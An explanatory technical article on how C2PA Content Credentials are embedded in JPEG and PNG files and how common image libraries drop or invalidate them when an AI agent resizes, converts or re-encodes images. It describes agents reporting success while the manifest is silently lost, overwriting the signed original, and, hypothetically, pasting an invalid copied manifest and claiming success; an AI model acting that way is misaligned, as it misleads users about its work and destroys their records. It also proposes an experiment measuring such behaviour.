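# How AI agents lose C2PA Content Credentials when they resize, convert or re-encode images

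## What a Content Credential is and how it is attached to an image

Content Credentials are signed records of where a digital file came from and what has happened to it since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit standards body under the Linux Foundation, publishes the standard for them, which is also commonly called C2PA. Cameras, image editors and AI image generators that follow the standard write the record into the image file, where anyone who receives the file can check it. An AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks by running code or calling tools on the user's files, can easily lose the record when it resizes, converts or re-encodes the image.

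Suppose a photographer asks an agent to shrink a JPEG from a C2PA-enabled camera to 1,200 pixels across for her website. The agent writes a few lines of code, confirms that the new file opens at the right width, and reports that the work is done. But when a visitor to the site uploads the new image to a public verification tool, the tool finds no Content Credentials. Nobody asked the agent to remove them, and no warning appeared. The camera's record survives only in the photographer's original file.

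C2PA released version 1.0 of the standard in December 2021 and has revised it often. Leonard Rosenthol (2025), of Adobe, announced version 2.2 on 5 May 2025. Version 2.3 is dated 5 January 2026 on its title page but December 2025 in its version history. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), dated 8 July, lists 2.4 as the current version.

### The parts of a manifest

"Content Credential" is the public name for what engineers call a manifest, a signed set of statements about one version of a file. In version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026), every manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a claim signature.

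An assertion is a single statement. One might give the camera model and the location of the shot, and another might hold a thumbnail. Others list the edits made (actions) or identify an earlier file the image derives from (an ingredient). One assertion in every standard manifest holds a hash of the image file. A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a program computes from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different number.

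For each assertion, the claim lists its address inside the manifest and a hash of its contents. The software or camera firmware that assembles the assertions and the claim, which C2PA calls the claim generator, then signs the claim with a private key. A certificate stored with the signature identifies the key's holder.

The signature directly covers only the claim. The claim contains a hash of each assertion, and one of those assertions contains a hash of the image, so the signature indirectly protects the assertions and the image too. If someone alters the camera model in an assertion, the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they then update that hash, the claim changes and the signature is no longer valid.

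The claim also separates "created" assertions, which C2PA attributes to the signer, from "gathered" assertions, which the software only collected, such as a caption that a person typed in. The same signature covers both kinds, but C2PA does not attribute gathered assertions to the signer.

A file can accumulate several manifests, which are kept in a container called the manifest store. If a camera signs a photograph and two compliant editors then alter it, the file can carry three manifests. The last one in the store is the active manifest, which describes the current file. The image hashes in the earlier manifests match earlier versions of the image, so a verifier cannot check them against the current file.

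### Where the store sits in the file

C2PA packs the store in JUMBF, the JPEG universal metadata box format, an ISO standard for nesting labelled boxes inside one another. Software can address any box by its path, much as it would a file in a folder. A simple store has this shape:

```
c2pa                            manifest store
└── urn:c2pa:...                manifest (the last one is active)
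    ├── c2pa.assertions         assertion store
    │   ├── c2pa.actions.v2
    │   ├── c2pa.metadata
    │   ├── c2pa.thumbnail.claim
    │   └── c2pa.hash.data      hash of the image file
    ├── c2pa.claim.v2           claim
    └── c2pa.signature          claim signature
```

A JPEG file is a sequence of segments, most of which begin with a two-byte marker for the type and a two-byte length. The format reserves a group of markers for applications, and the C2PA store goes into segments with one of these, APP11 (the bytes FF EB). Because the maximum two-byte length is 65,535, a larger store has to span several consecutive APP11 segments.

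PNG files consist of chunks, each with a length, a four-letter type, the data and a checksum. The store goes into a chunk of type caBX. Under the PNG specification, the capital fourth letter marks the chunk as unsafe to copy, which means that an editor without support for that chunk type should leave it out after changing the image data. A PNG editor without C2PA support is therefore following the specification when it discards the credential after such a change.

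In both formats, a viewer without C2PA support skips the store and displays the picture as usual, so nothing looks wrong when the store is gone. Some older formats, such as BMP, have no place for such data. For these, C2PA allows an external manifest, which is kept on a server separately from the image. If the image can hold XMP metadata, C2PA recommends putting a link to the external manifest there. An edit that discards the XMP also discards the link.

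EXIF, IPTC and XMP are three older kinds of image metadata. EXIF mostly holds what the camera recorded, such as exposure, time and GPS position. IPTC fields hold captions, credits and rights information. XMP is a more general container that can hold either sort. Any program can rewrite these fields, and the fields alone provide no way to detect the change. *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) gives attribution as the main benefit of moving the same information into a manifest, because a reader can then tie a statement to whoever made it.

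If a credentialed photograph has a GPS position in its EXIF data and the manifest's hash covers those bytes, a verifier can tell whether the position has changed since signing. But according to C2PA, the signer vouches for the position only if they repeat it in a created assertion.

### Hard binding: which bytes count

The hard binding is the assertion that holds the image's hash, and it ties the manifest to one exact file. C2PA permits three hash functions for new manifests (SHA-256, SHA-384 and SHA-512) and several ways of applying them. For JPEG and PNG it recommends a "general box hash", which lists the file's segments or chunks by name and gives hashes for their contents. The older byte-range method works on the same principle and is easier to follow.

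There is an obvious difficulty in putting a hash of a file inside that same file: writing the hash changes the bytes that it is supposed to summarise. C2PA's answer is to leave the manifest store out of the calculation. A byte-range assertion records where the gap starts and how long it is. In the specification's own example the gap starts at byte 9,960 and runs for 4,213 bytes, so the hash covers everything before byte 9,960 and everything from byte 14,173 to the end of the file:

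hash = SHA-256( bytes 0 to 9,959, then bytes 14,173 to the end )

The position and length of the manifest store are not fixed until it is in the file, so the claim generator works in passes. It first embeds a provisional manifest with blank space for the hash and signature. It then writes the store's position and length into the assertion and hashes the rest of the file. Finally, it signs the claim and fits the signature into the reserved space without shifting any other byte. C2PA suggests initially reserving 25 kilobytes of padding for the signature.

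In a JPEG, the range excluded from the hash includes the markers and lengths of the APP11 segments that carry the manifest store. In a PNG, it includes the length and type of the caBX chunk. A claim generator may also exclude ordinary metadata such as EXIF, but nothing else, and it must choose the excluded ranges so that tampering inside them could not change how the image appears. C2PA prefers that the hash include the metadata wherever possible. When it does, correcting a typo in an EXIF caption can break the match even though the picture hasn't changed. If a manifest excludes more than the store, a verifier reports this as informational.

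The hash covers everything else in the file. A PNG stores pixel values exactly, so raising a single value from 120 to 121 changes the bytes and produces an entirely different SHA-256 hash. The match can also fail when every pixel stays the same, because compressing the same PNG again at a different setting can change the bytes. Saving a JPEG a second time normally breaks the match too.

C2PA deliberately designed a hard binding to match a single file, so every edited version or rendition of that file fails the match. C2PA uses "rendition" to mean the result of a "non-editorial transformation" such as scaling or re-encoding, which is what the photographer asked for. C2PA therefore recognises that a smaller copy can show the same scene with the same meaning, but the hash check fails on that copy just as it would if someone had painted a person out of the frame. This looks like the right choice,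 because a test loose enough to allow resizing would have to judge how alike two pictures are, and a forger could make changes small enough to pass. As a result, even an innocent resize needs a new manifest.

C2PA also defines soft bindings, which are invisible watermarks in the image or fingerprints computed from its content. They can still identify an image after its bytes have changed. If a repository has kept a copy of the manifest, software can use a soft binding to find it, but C2PA does not allow a soft binding to replace a hard binding.

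### What a verifier can report

A verifier, called a validator in C2PA's documents, finds the active manifest and checks the signature and certificate. It then compares each assertion with its hash in the claim, and finally compares the file with the hard binding. For the person looking at the image, this process has one of four results.

| Result | What the verifier found |
|---|---|
| Trusted | The manifest is intact, the file matches it, and the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. |
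| Valid | The manifest is intact and the file matches it, but the signer may not be on the trust list. |
| Invalid | A check failed: for example, the file's bytes do not match the hash, or someone altered the claim after signing. |
| No Content Credentials found | The verifier located no manifest for the file. |

C2PA classes signingCredential.untrusted, the code for an unlisted signer (the second row), as a failure code, but a manifest with that code can still be valid. A script that treats every failure code as a sign of damage will mistake a file from an unknown signer for a tampered one.

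C2PA states that verification shows that the manifest is well formed and free from tampering, and whether its signer is on a known list. Neither of the two good results establishes that the manifest's statements are true. A camera can produce a trusted manifest for a staged scene or for a photograph of a screen. The history can also be incomplete, because someone may edit an image with a tool that records nothing and then have a later tool sign the result. C2PA holds that a viewer can still rely on the signer of the active manifest in such a case. That is reasonable, but the viewer has only that signer's assurance about the present state of the file and no account of the missing step.

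*C2PA Content Credentials Explained* concedes that the system is no cure-all for misinformation. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short outside white paper summarising a longer technical study, is harsher. It argues that C2PA may mislead people who depend on it too early and should not yet carry weight in financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. A picture editor who fully accepts this objection to treating a credential as proof could still want the camera's record kept as one lead among several.

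C2PA advises verifiers not to display information from a manifest that fails validation, or from a file that does not match its manifest. A verifier that displays it anyway must warn that the information is invalid and should not be attributed to the signer. Copying the camera's old manifest into the shrunken photograph would cause validation to fail because the image hash would no longer match, even though the signature would still be valid.

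The photographer's picture ends up in the last row of the table, which is the least informative of the four. C2PA says this result means that either the file did not come from a conforming tool or something stripped the credentials during handling, and the verifier cannot tell which. C2PA advises treating content with missing credentials cautiously, so a genuine photograph that had a signed history now gets the same treatment as an image that never had one.

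## How a routine edit by an agent loses the manifest

The photographer's agent lost the camera's record by editing the photo in the ordinary way. Image software normally cannot resize a JPEG in its compressed form, so it decodes the file into a grid of pixel values, scales the grid and passes the result to an encoder, which writes an entirely new file. Programmers call this re-encoding. The grid holds only colours, so metadata reaches the new file only if the software copies it separately. Image libraries commonly have a way to copy EXIF data and colour profiles, but they tend to miss C2PA data, which is much newer.

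### One resize in Pillow

Say the original measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, so the website copy should be 1,200 by 900. An agent working in Python would probably use Pillow, the language's usual imaging library, and a few lines are enough:

```python
from PIL import Image

with Image.open("harbour.jpg") as img:             # 4000 x 3000
    small = img.resize((1200, 900), Image.Resampling.LANCZOS)
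    small.save("harbour-1200.jpg", quality=85)

with Image.open("harbour-1200.jpg") as check:
    print(check.size)                              # (1200, 900)
```

When the script opens the photograph, Pillow reads the segments at the front of the file and stops where the compressed picture begins. Pillow's source code for this format, *JPEG (JFIF) file handling*, puts the contents of every application segment, including APP11, into a list called `applist`, so the camera's whole manifest store is in memory at this point.

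Calling `resize` makes Pillow decode the picture into 12 million pixels of three bytes each, or 36 megabytes. Pillow then calculates each of the 1.08 million new pixels as a weighted average of the old pixels around the same spot. It copies the `info` dictionary, which holds the metadata that the library recognises, such as EXIF and the colour profile, to a new image object. It does not copy `applist`, so the new object has no manifest store.

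Saving the file would have dropped the manifest anyway. Pillow writes EXIF, XMP and the colour profile only if they are passed as arguments to `save`, and this script passes only a quality setting. The only metadata Pillow copies from the original by default is a text comment. If the agent had used `thumbnail`, which shrinks the opened image in place, the APP11 data would still have been in memory during the save, but Pillow would not have written it to the new file.

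Here are the segments of the two files. The layout on the left is an example, since camera makers differ in the number and order of segments. The layout on the right follows from the saving code.

```
harbour.jpg (4000 x 3000)            harbour-1200.jpg (1200 x 900)

SOI    start of image                SOI    start of image
APP1   EXIF                          APP0   JFIF header (new)
APP1   XMP                           DQT    compression tables (new)
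APP2   colour profile                SOF0   dimensions: 1200 x 900
APP11  C2PA store, part 1            DHT    Huffman tables (new)
APP11  C2PA store, part 2            SOS    compressed picture (new)
DQT    compression tables            EOI    end of image
SOF0   dimensions: 4000 x 3000
DHT    Huffman tables
SOS    compressed picture
EOI    end of image
```

A more careful agent might pass on the metadata it knows about:

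```python
small.save("harbour-1200.jpg", quality=85,
           exif=img.info.get("exif", b""),
           xmp=img.info.get("xmp"),
           icc_profile=img.info.get("icc_profile"))
```

This restores both APP1 segments and APP2, but not APP11. The careful version is more misleading than the bare one because someone who inspects the new file will find the camera model, the time and the GPS position, and may suppose that everything came through. The agent can also truthfully report that it kept the EXIF, the XMP and the colour profile. If the original's manifest is on a server and the XMP contains the link to it, the link survives too, but that manifest contains a hash of the original, larger file and does not match the resized one.

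In both versions, the signed original is still on the photographer's disk. But if the agent instead overwrites the original with the resized picture, which is a fair reading of "resize this photo", it may destroy the only copy with a working manifest.

### Other libraries

libvips is a fast image library written in C, and sharp, a popular library for resizing images in JavaScript, runs on top of it. libvips loses the manifest earlier than Pillow does. Debian's *jpeg2vips.c*, the JPEG reader from libvips 8.18.0, tells the underlying decoder to save three kinds of application segment: APP1 for EXIF and XMP, APP2 for the colour profile and APP13 for IPTC. The decoder skips APP11, so the store never enters memory as metadata and no later setting can bring it back.

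sharp then adds a stricter default of its own. Socket's *Comparing version 0.33.0-alpha.11 to 0.33.0-rc.2*, a comparison of two pre-release versions of the package, lists `keepMetadata: 0` among the default options. The meaning of the zero comes out in a build record on Coveralls (2026) for imagor, an image server that also uses libvips: zero tells libvips to keep no metadata, and overrides the library's own default. A programmer can ask sharp to keep more. A change to the package that Snyk reproduces partly retires the general `withMetadata()` in favour of `withExif()` and `withIccProfile()`. None of these can recover an APP11 segment that libvips never read.

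It is less clear whether ImageMagick, a command-line program and library, keeps the manifest. It generally carries metadata through a resize unless the user adds `-strip`, which removes profiles, comments and common metadata chunks, according to Simplified Guide. *Read/Write JPEG Image Format*, a 2021 copy of ImageMagick's JPEG code, contains a general-purpose routine that collects the data from application segments and joins segments with the same number into one block. It is unknown whether the program writes an APP11 block back out.

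Even if it does, joining the segments could damage the store, because each segment of a split store has a small header that readers use to put the pieces back in order. ImageMagick has had trouble with long metadata before. In an older thread on its forum, *Large XMP metadata corrupted in JPEG-to-JPEG conversion*, a user ran a plain `-resize` on a JPEG with a very long XMP record. The output still contained the XMP, but the metadata program ExifTool could no longer find the long part of it, and a second conversion cut it off at 64 kilobytes.

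Newer versions of ImageMagick have some C2PA support. ImageMagick's *Content Provenance and Authenticity*, a page for version 7.1.2-36, gives a command that inspects and verifies a manifest. Its sample commands also include a resize and a PNG-to-WebP conversion, but the page doesn't state what happens to a manifest in either. Since it describes no way to sign a new manifest, the only open question is whether an ordinary ImageMagick resize removes the old one or leaves it invalid.

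GD is the image library commonly used with PHP, including by WordPress, which makes several smaller copies of each uploaded picture. In *C2PA metadata testing* (October 2025), the developer ironprogrammer published a few lines of code that stop WordPress from removing metadata. According to a comment in the code, this works only when WordPress resizes with Imagick, PHP's interface to ImageMagick, because GD always strips profiles.

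ffmpeg, which mainly converts video, appears to discard C2PA data as unknown metadata, but the evidence for this is a remark by a freelance engineer, 太田 (Ota, 2025), in *【C2PA】ffmpegで変換して署名する*, a Japanese post about converting a file and then signing it. Ota also reports that most tools had no C2PA support as of 14 October 2025.

| Library | Default on a resize | What its option to keep metadata covers | Does that include C2PA data? |
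|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow (JPEG) | Keeps only a text comment | EXIF, XMP and colour profile, each passed by hand | No |
| libvips (JPEG) | Keeps the metadata it has read | EXIF, XMP, IPTC and colour profile | No, it does not read APP11 |
| sharp (JPEG) | Keeps nothing | At most what libvips has read | No |
| ImageMagick | Carries XMP across; `-strip` removes metadata | No separate option needed for XMP | Unknown |
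| GD | Strips profiles | WordPress's setting has no effect on it | No |
| OpenCV | Gives the script a bare array of pixels | Unknown | Unknown |
| ffmpeg | Appears to discard C2PA data | Unknown | Unknown |

The Pillow and libvips rows are the best supported, because they are based on the libraries' code. The GD row is based on one developer's comment, and the ffmpeg row on one engineer's impression from working with a video.

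### Missing, invalid or new

An edited image can have no manifest, an unchanged copy of the original manifest that no longer matches the file, or a new manifest made for the edited version. If an agent runs the first script above, the output has no manifest, and the verifier reports "No Content Credentials found".

An image that loses its manifest may still carry other evidence of its origin. Some AI image generators also put an invisible watermark into the pixels, and it can survive decoding and scaling when the manifest does not. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) sorts images by whether they have a valid manifest and whether a detector finds an AI watermark. An AI-generated image that had both, but lost its manifest in a careless resize, falls into the "Fragile Provenance" group. The watermark is still evidence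 of an AI origin, but no valid manifest confirms it or adds detail. A camera photograph that loses its manifest and has no watermark falls into the "Silent Zone", the group with neither signal.

To test how well the watermark lasts, they also applied three separate treatments to 500 watermarked images. They compressed the images at JPEG quality 80, cropped and rescaled them, and simulated a screenshot by shrinking them to 75 per cent, compressing them and enlarging them again. Their combined check of manifest and watermark classified every image correctly under all three treatments. None of the treatments was as severe as shrinking a picture to 30 per cent of its width and leaving it there, so the result is only weak evidence of how the watermark would fare under the photographer's kind of resize.

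An agent that notices the loss may try to copy the old store into the new file. Pillow makes this fairly easy because its saving code takes raw bytes through an argument called `extra` and writes them to the new file unchanged. A script could rebuild the APP11 segments from `applist` and pass them in. (A script that used the older `app` dictionary would get only the last APP11 segment, because each segment overwrites the one before.) The new file would then contain an exact copy of the camera's store.

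If the agent copied the old manifest into the resized file, the manifest would fail validation because the camera computed its hash from the original, larger file. The agent cannot correct the stored hash without breaking the camera's signature, and it does not have the camera's private key to sign the manifest again. If the agent signs with a different key, it is creating a new manifest rather than copying the old one.

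An invalid manifest may well be worse for the photographer than no manifest at all, because it gives viewers a reason to suspect a genuine photograph. When the hash does not match, a validator returns the failure code `assertion.dataHash.mismatch`. The code is accurate, since the file did change after the camera signed it, but the validator would return the same code if a forger had pasted the camera's manifest into an unrelated picture. A viewer who sees a warning about altered content will probably think of forgery before thinking of a smaller copy made for a website.

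Copying the old store still has some value, because the signature over the claim remains valid, as do the assertions that the claim lists, including any thumbnail the camera stored. A forensic examiner could compare the thumbnail with the shrunken picture, see that they show the same scene and look for the original. But this requires expecting the mismatch and knowing how to interpret it, which an ordinary visitor to the website won't. Copying is therefore a poor default, though deleting the old store without keeping the original somewhere is hardly better.

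Writing a new manifest is the only way to get a smaller file that validates. Ota did this with a test video from Truepic, which makes software for verified capture. Ota extracted the old manifest with c2patool, an open-source command-line program for reading and writing manifests, halved the video's width and height with ffmpeg, and then signed the smaller file with a manifest naming the original as its parent. c2patool reported the result as "Valid", but the signature came from a test certificate, which gives a public verifier no basis for trusting it. The steps for an image and the choice of signer need more care than this experiment took.

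A new manifest can also be valid but omit the image's history. To show that a signature does not make a manifest complete, Nemecek and colleagues signed AI-generated images with manifests that recorded only an edit in a program they called PhotoEditor, not the AI origin. An agent could do much the same by accident if it resized an AI-generated picture, lost the manifest, and then signed the result as a fresh edit without citing the original. A verifier would then report the new manifest as valid despite the loss, which is a good reason to check a new manifest's contents as well as its status.

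### Resizing, converting, recompressing and editing metadata

Resizing is the clearest case, since it changes the image's dimensions, nearly all its pixel values and its compressed data. *Keep C2PA content credentials through image optimization*, from the developers of mod_pagespeed, an image optimiser for web servers, states, "No transform preserves both a new image size and the original signed manifest."

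Converting an image to another format also changes where the manifest store has to go. A JPEG holds it in APP11 segments, which PNG doesn't have, so software that converted a JPEG to PNG would have to extract the store and write it into a caBX chunk. Even if the software did this perfectly, the hash check would fail because the PNG contains none of the JPEG's compressed data. This is true even though the PNG can reproduce the decoded pixels exactly.

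Recompression makes a file smaller without changing its dimensions or format, usually by saving it at a lower quality. A manifest with a standard hard binding cannot stay valid after this edit, even if the software copies it across unchanged, because the compressed picture data changes and C2PA does not allow a signer to exclude that data from the hash. The mod_pagespeed developers nevertheless say that their module produces a smaller file with a valid manifest when it recompresses a signed JPEG at its original size and copies the APP11 segment across. The module leaves signed images alone when it would have to resize or convert them.

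An optional setting in the same module copies the caBX chunk into recompressed PNGs, and the developers cite tests confirming that the output chunk is byte-identical to the input chunk. An invalid copy would also pass those tests, so someone has to run a validator on the output to learn whether the manifest still works.

Software can edit an image's metadata without decoding the picture. ExifTool, for example, can correct a caption and copy the compressed image data unchanged. The manifest store usually stays in the file, but whether it remains valid depends on which bytes the signer excluded from the hash. A question on ExifTool's forum, *Any way to clean up AI tag (only) with exiftools?*, includes an example from a picture edited with Adobe's generative fill. The hash in that example excludes only the 13,442 bytes starting at byte 80, so changing the year in a copyright line anywhere else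 in the file breaks the match. Lengthening a field before the manifest store can do further harm, because the store moves and the excluded range no longer lines up with it.

So a caption edit often leaves an invalid manifest, while a resize through the usual libraries leaves none. A common exception is a request to remove the GPS position from a photograph before posting it. The agent may run a command that strips all metadata, because that command is shorter and certain to remove the location. If the command also removes the C2PA segments, the photographer loses the whole signed record, even though the request was only about one field.

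### Why the agent does not notice

An agent cannot detect the loss by looking at the picture. A vision model receives an image as pixel values, which come from the same decoding step that leaves out the manifest. The model can compare the sharpness, colour and framing of the large and small photographs, but all three can be perfect when the manifest is missing.

The libraries don't warn about the loss either, although they raise errors for other problems. Pillow stops with an error if a script tries to save an image with a transparent background as a JPEG, because the format cannot store transparency. The agent has to fix this before it can finish, usually by choosing a background colour. Pillow also raises an error when the EXIF or XMP data passed to it is too long. But when it leaves out a segment that it read from the original, the save succeeds and the agent gets no warning.

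The libvips code that Debian distributes has a line that prints a message about each application segment it ignores, but the compiler includes that line only in debugging builds, which hardly anyone runs. The mod_pagespeed developers write of optimisers in general that "nothing in your pipeline tells you it happened."

Programmers repair lost metadata when the effect is visible, but an image that loses its manifest looks the same. Many cameras save an upright photograph on its side and record the rotation in EXIF, so a script that discards EXIF produces a sideways picture, which a user or a vision model can spot at once. Similarly, the change to imagor recorded on Coveralls was meant to preserve metadata on export, and the only specific item mentioned in its title is the delay between frames in a GIF, without which an animation plays at the wrong speed.

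The way people define success also leaves out the manifest. The photographer asked for a picture 1,200 pixels wide. The agent checks the width of the new file, and an automated test for the same task would probably check the width, the format and perhaps the file size. The new file passes all of these checks, so the job counts as complete even though the manifest is gone. Researchers in AI safety would call this loss a side effect, meaning a change that the task did not require and that the measure of success does not penalise.

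The frustrating part is how little it would take to find out beforehand. With the original open in Pillow, an agent can test for a C2PA store like this:

```python
has_c2pa = any(name == "APP11" and b"c2pa" in data
               for name, data in img.applist)
```

Searching for the text "c2pa" is safer than relying on the label at the start of the segment. Krawetz (2024), in *JPEG APP "JPN"*, reports that most JPEG files label these segments "JP" but Microsoft Designer seemed to use "JPN". Finding the text shows that the file has a manifest, though not whether the manifest is valid. That would be enough for the agent to keep the original and tell the photographer that the website copy won't have the camera's credentials.

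### How to measure the loss

The source code shows what happens to a manifest when an agent runs a particular script. Neither Nemecek and colleagues nor Ota measured how often agents write such scripts or mention the loss afterwards. Both used their own fixed procedures and signed their files after editing them. A direct test of agents would not be difficult to build.

An experiment to test this would start with JPEG and PNG files whose manifests validate, signed with a test certificate so that anyone can reproduce them, and some unsigned files as controls. Each trial would give an agent one file and one of five tasks: shrink it to a given width, convert it to another format, bring it under a given file size, correct a caption, or build a small web page with a gallery. The web page task matters because the image edit is incidental to it, and the user may never learn that the edit happened.

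There would be four versions of the request. The first would mention only the edit, the second would add "keep the metadata", and the third would instead add "keep the Content Credentials". The fourth would also mention only the edit, but a project instructions file in the same folder would state that the organisation preserves provenance. Comparing the results would separate agents that don't think of the manifest from agents that think of it but fail to preserve it.

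The agents would work in three environments, one with Pillow, one with sharp and one with ImageMagick. Half the trials would also include c2patool and a signing key that the agent has permission to use. Before testing any agent, the experimenters should run a plain resize script in each environment as a baseline. If the Pillow script loses every manifest, an agent that uses Pillow in the ordinary way does no worse than the script, and the interesting agents are those that do something else.

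After each trial, a validator would examine every image the agent produced and sort it into one of these groups:

- no manifest
- a manifest that fails validation
- a valid new manifest that cites the original
- a valid new manifest that does not cite it

The experimenters would also hash the original file before and after the edit, to catch agents that overwrote it. They would read the agent's commands and final message to see whether it looked for a manifest and whether it told the user about a loss. A single pass rate would hide the difference between an agent that drops the manifest, keeps the original and says so, and one that silently pastes in an invalid copy of the manifest, although the first serves the photographer far better.

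Five tasks, four wordings and three environments make 60 combinations. With 20 trials of each, one model would need 1,200 runs. Twenty trials are too few to estimate the rate for a single combination precisely, since an observed rate of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Pooling the 300 trials for each wording reduces the margin to about 6 points if the trials are independent, which is enough to detect any effect that would matter in practice. The files should be new to the agents, and nothing in the folder should reveal the purpose of the test, such as a filename with "c2pa" in it.

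When an agent resizes images with Pillow or sharp and the request mentions only the edit, the loss rate will probably be close to 100 per cent, because no ordinary call to either library preserves the manifest. It is much harder to guess how often the agent will disclose the loss, or what it will do if the user asks for Content Credentials by name and it has no signing key. An honest agent would say that it cannot produce a resized image with valid credentials, but one trying to complete the task may copy the original manifest store into the new file and report success.

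## What C2PA requires of a tool that edits an image

C2PA does not require an image editor to write a manifest, but it sets strict conditions for any manifest that a tool writes. Pillow therefore breaks no C2PA rule when it writes a smaller JPEG without the camera's manifest, and neither does the photographer's agent when it delivers that copy without credentials. If the agent signs the copy, it must meet many requirements and can get them wrong.

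### Whether an editor must keep an existing manifest

The stated aim of *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, is "global, opt-in, adoption" of provenance techniques. Like internet standards generally, it uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason.

A few passages come close to requiring tools to preserve provenance. In the introduction, C2PA writes that an asset's existing provenance "is preserved" each time someone changes the asset, and its design goals include maintaining provenance across multiple tools. These passages contain no "shall" or "should" and describe how the system works when every tool takes part.

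Under C2PA's rule on ingredients, when a tool makes a new file from one that already has manifests, those manifests "should" go into the new file's manifest store. But this recommendation is part of the instructions for creating a claim, so it doesn't apply to a tool that creates no claim.

C2PA's strongest wording is in its rules for JUMBF boxes. Tools must turn on two switches, Requestable and Label Present, for every box in a manifest. Any box with both switches on "shall be maintained in any updated C2PA Manifest Store", because something else may refer to it by its address. A tool that updates a store therefore may not drop the camera's manifest. However, the file that Pillow saves has no store to update, and the rule does not require anyone to create one.

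It is debatable whether an editor has "updated" a store when it re-encodes the picture and builds a store for the new file. If it hasn't, only the "should" applies. This makes little difference in practice, because a validator returns a failure code if a new manifest cites the camera's manifest but the store doesn't contain it.

C2PA also publishes non-binding implementation guidance. It does not recommend removing a manifest store completely, unless the tool moves the store to a server and leaves a link in the file. It also does not recommend replacing one store with another, because this changes the asset's whole provenance. However, C2PA acknowledges that a publisher may want to remove capture and editing details and leave only its own information. According to the guidance, many publishers, including the New York Times, remove image metadata.

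C2PA has a good reason not to require tools to preserve Content Credentials in every case. Its principles strongly encourage developers to let creators control whether certain provenance data is included, and a photographer working somewhere dangerous may need to publish a picture without a signed record of where she was. A strict requirement would take that choice away. But this doesn't justify an agent dropping a photographer's credentials when she never chose to remove them.

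C2PA's conformance programme does not bind ordinary libraries such as Pillow. Its requirements apply to companies that apply to the programme and sign a legal agreement with C2PA, according to *C2PA conformance program* by the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), an Adobe-led group that publishes open-source C2PA software. In a post announcing its deployment guidance, C2PA points organisations towards tools that "attach and preserve credentials by default", advice that would be unnecessary if the standard already bound every tool.

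A developer working to version 2.4 should check the names of actions and codes against that version, because C2PA added several actions in 2.3 alone, and deprecated old versions of the action and ingredient assertions.

### The action rules

An agent that decides to credential its resized copy needs a standard manifest, the ordinary kind, which C2PA allows only if it meets these conditions:

- It has exactly one hard binding.
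- It has at most one ingredient with the relationship `parentOf`.
- Exactly one of its actions assertions contains a `c2pa.created` or `c2pa.opened` action.

The last condition dates from version 2.1, which C2PA released in September 2024. `c2pa.created` means that the asset is new, as when a camera takes a photograph or a model generates a picture. `c2pa.opened` means that the tool started from an existing asset. This action must cite exactly one ingredient, with the relationship `parentOf`.

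For a resize, the correct first action is `c2pa.opened`. An agent could easily choose `c2pa.created` instead, because its script creates a new file on disk. A manifest that began with `c2pa.created` and had no ingredient could still meet all three conditions, but the photograph would then appear to have originated in the agent's script.

The remaining actions record what the tool did next. The table paraphrases the short definitions of `c2pa.converted`, `c2pa.cropped` and `c2pa.edited` in the source code of *s2pa 0.1.0*, a third-party Rust package published on Docs.rs. The third column applies C2PA's test, under which a change is editorial if it alters the intent or meaning of the content.

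| Action | What it records | Is it editorial? |
|---|---|---|
| `c2pa.transcoded` | A change of encoding, including a change of resolution | No |
| `c2pa.repackaged` | A new container around the same encoded data | No |
| `c2pa.resized` | A change in dimensions or file size | Not in itself |
| `c2pa.converted` | A change of file format | Not in itself |
| `c2pa.cropped` | The removal of part of the picture | It depends on what the crop removes |
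| `c2pa.edited` | A general change that affects the meaning | Yes |

`c2pa.transcoded` suits the photographer's copy best, because the script both scales and re-encodes the picture. That action and `c2pa.repackaged` may cite the parent ingredient but don't have to, since `c2pa.opened` already does. Version 2.3 also added an action for proportional resizing. It would not apply if an agent squeezed the picture to fit a banner, and that distortion might well count as editorial if it changed how a person looked.

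Since version 2.3, C2PA has also recommended that every actions assertion include a field, `allActionsIncluded`, that indicates whether the list is complete. The same version began allowing tools to place actions among the gathered assertions, which C2PA does not attribute to the signer. An agent can declare the list complete if it ran the whole script itself, but if it received a half-edited file from someone else, it can vouch only for its own steps.

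C2PA also allows each action to carry its own indicator of AI use, so one file can show a human-made original and a later AI-assisted edit. This should matter to a photographer who worries about an AI label on her work. An AI agent chose to run the resize, but Pillow calculated the pixels by averaging, and no generative model was involved.

An agent has to record its own actions, such as a resize, in its own manifest. It can't add them to the camera's existing list of actions, because C2PA does not allow anyone to modify an assertion once a claim includes it. A validator would return `assertion.hashedURI.mismatch` if the agent altered that list, or `assertion.undeclared` if it added a separate assertion to the camera's manifest that the camera's claim does not mention.

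Here are the codes for the mistakes that an editing tool is most likely to make:

| Mistake | Failure code |
|---|---|
| A standard manifest has no hard binding | `claim.hardBindings.missing` |
| A manifest has more than one hard binding | `assertion.multipleHardBindings` |
| Two ingredients both claim to be the parent | `manifest.multipleParents` |
| An action lacks the ingredient it needs, or points to one that isn't there | `assertion.action.ingredientMismatch` |
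| An actions assertion has some other structural fault | `assertion.action.malformed` |
| The store lacks a manifest that an ingredient cites | `ingredient.manifest.missing` |
| An update manifest contains a hard binding, a thumbnail or a forbidden action | `manifest.update.invalid` |
| An update manifest has no parent, or more than one | `manifest.update.wrongParents` |

All these codes concern structure. A validator cannot detect that an agent recorded `c2pa.transcoded` after painting out a boat, because the file no longer contains the original pixels to compare against.

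### The ingredient assertion

An ingredient assertion gives one of three relationships between its file and the new one. C2PA uses `parentOf` for the common case, in which someone opens an asset in an editor, changes it and saves the result. It uses `componentOf` for a source the tool combined with others, such as a clip in a longer video, and `inputTo` for something a person gave to a generative model, such as a prompt or seed image.

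The tools make it easy to choose the wrong relationship. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *manifest def*, a reference for the JSON file that describes a new manifest, the default relationship is `componentOf`. If an agent lists the original photograph without setting this field, the manifest describes the photograph as one part of a composition and doesn't satisfy the rule for `c2pa.opened`. Reading the library's source may not help, because a comment in Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.84.0*, the CAI's Rust library, explains `componentOf` as "The current asset is a part of this ingredient", which is the reverse of C2PA's guidance.

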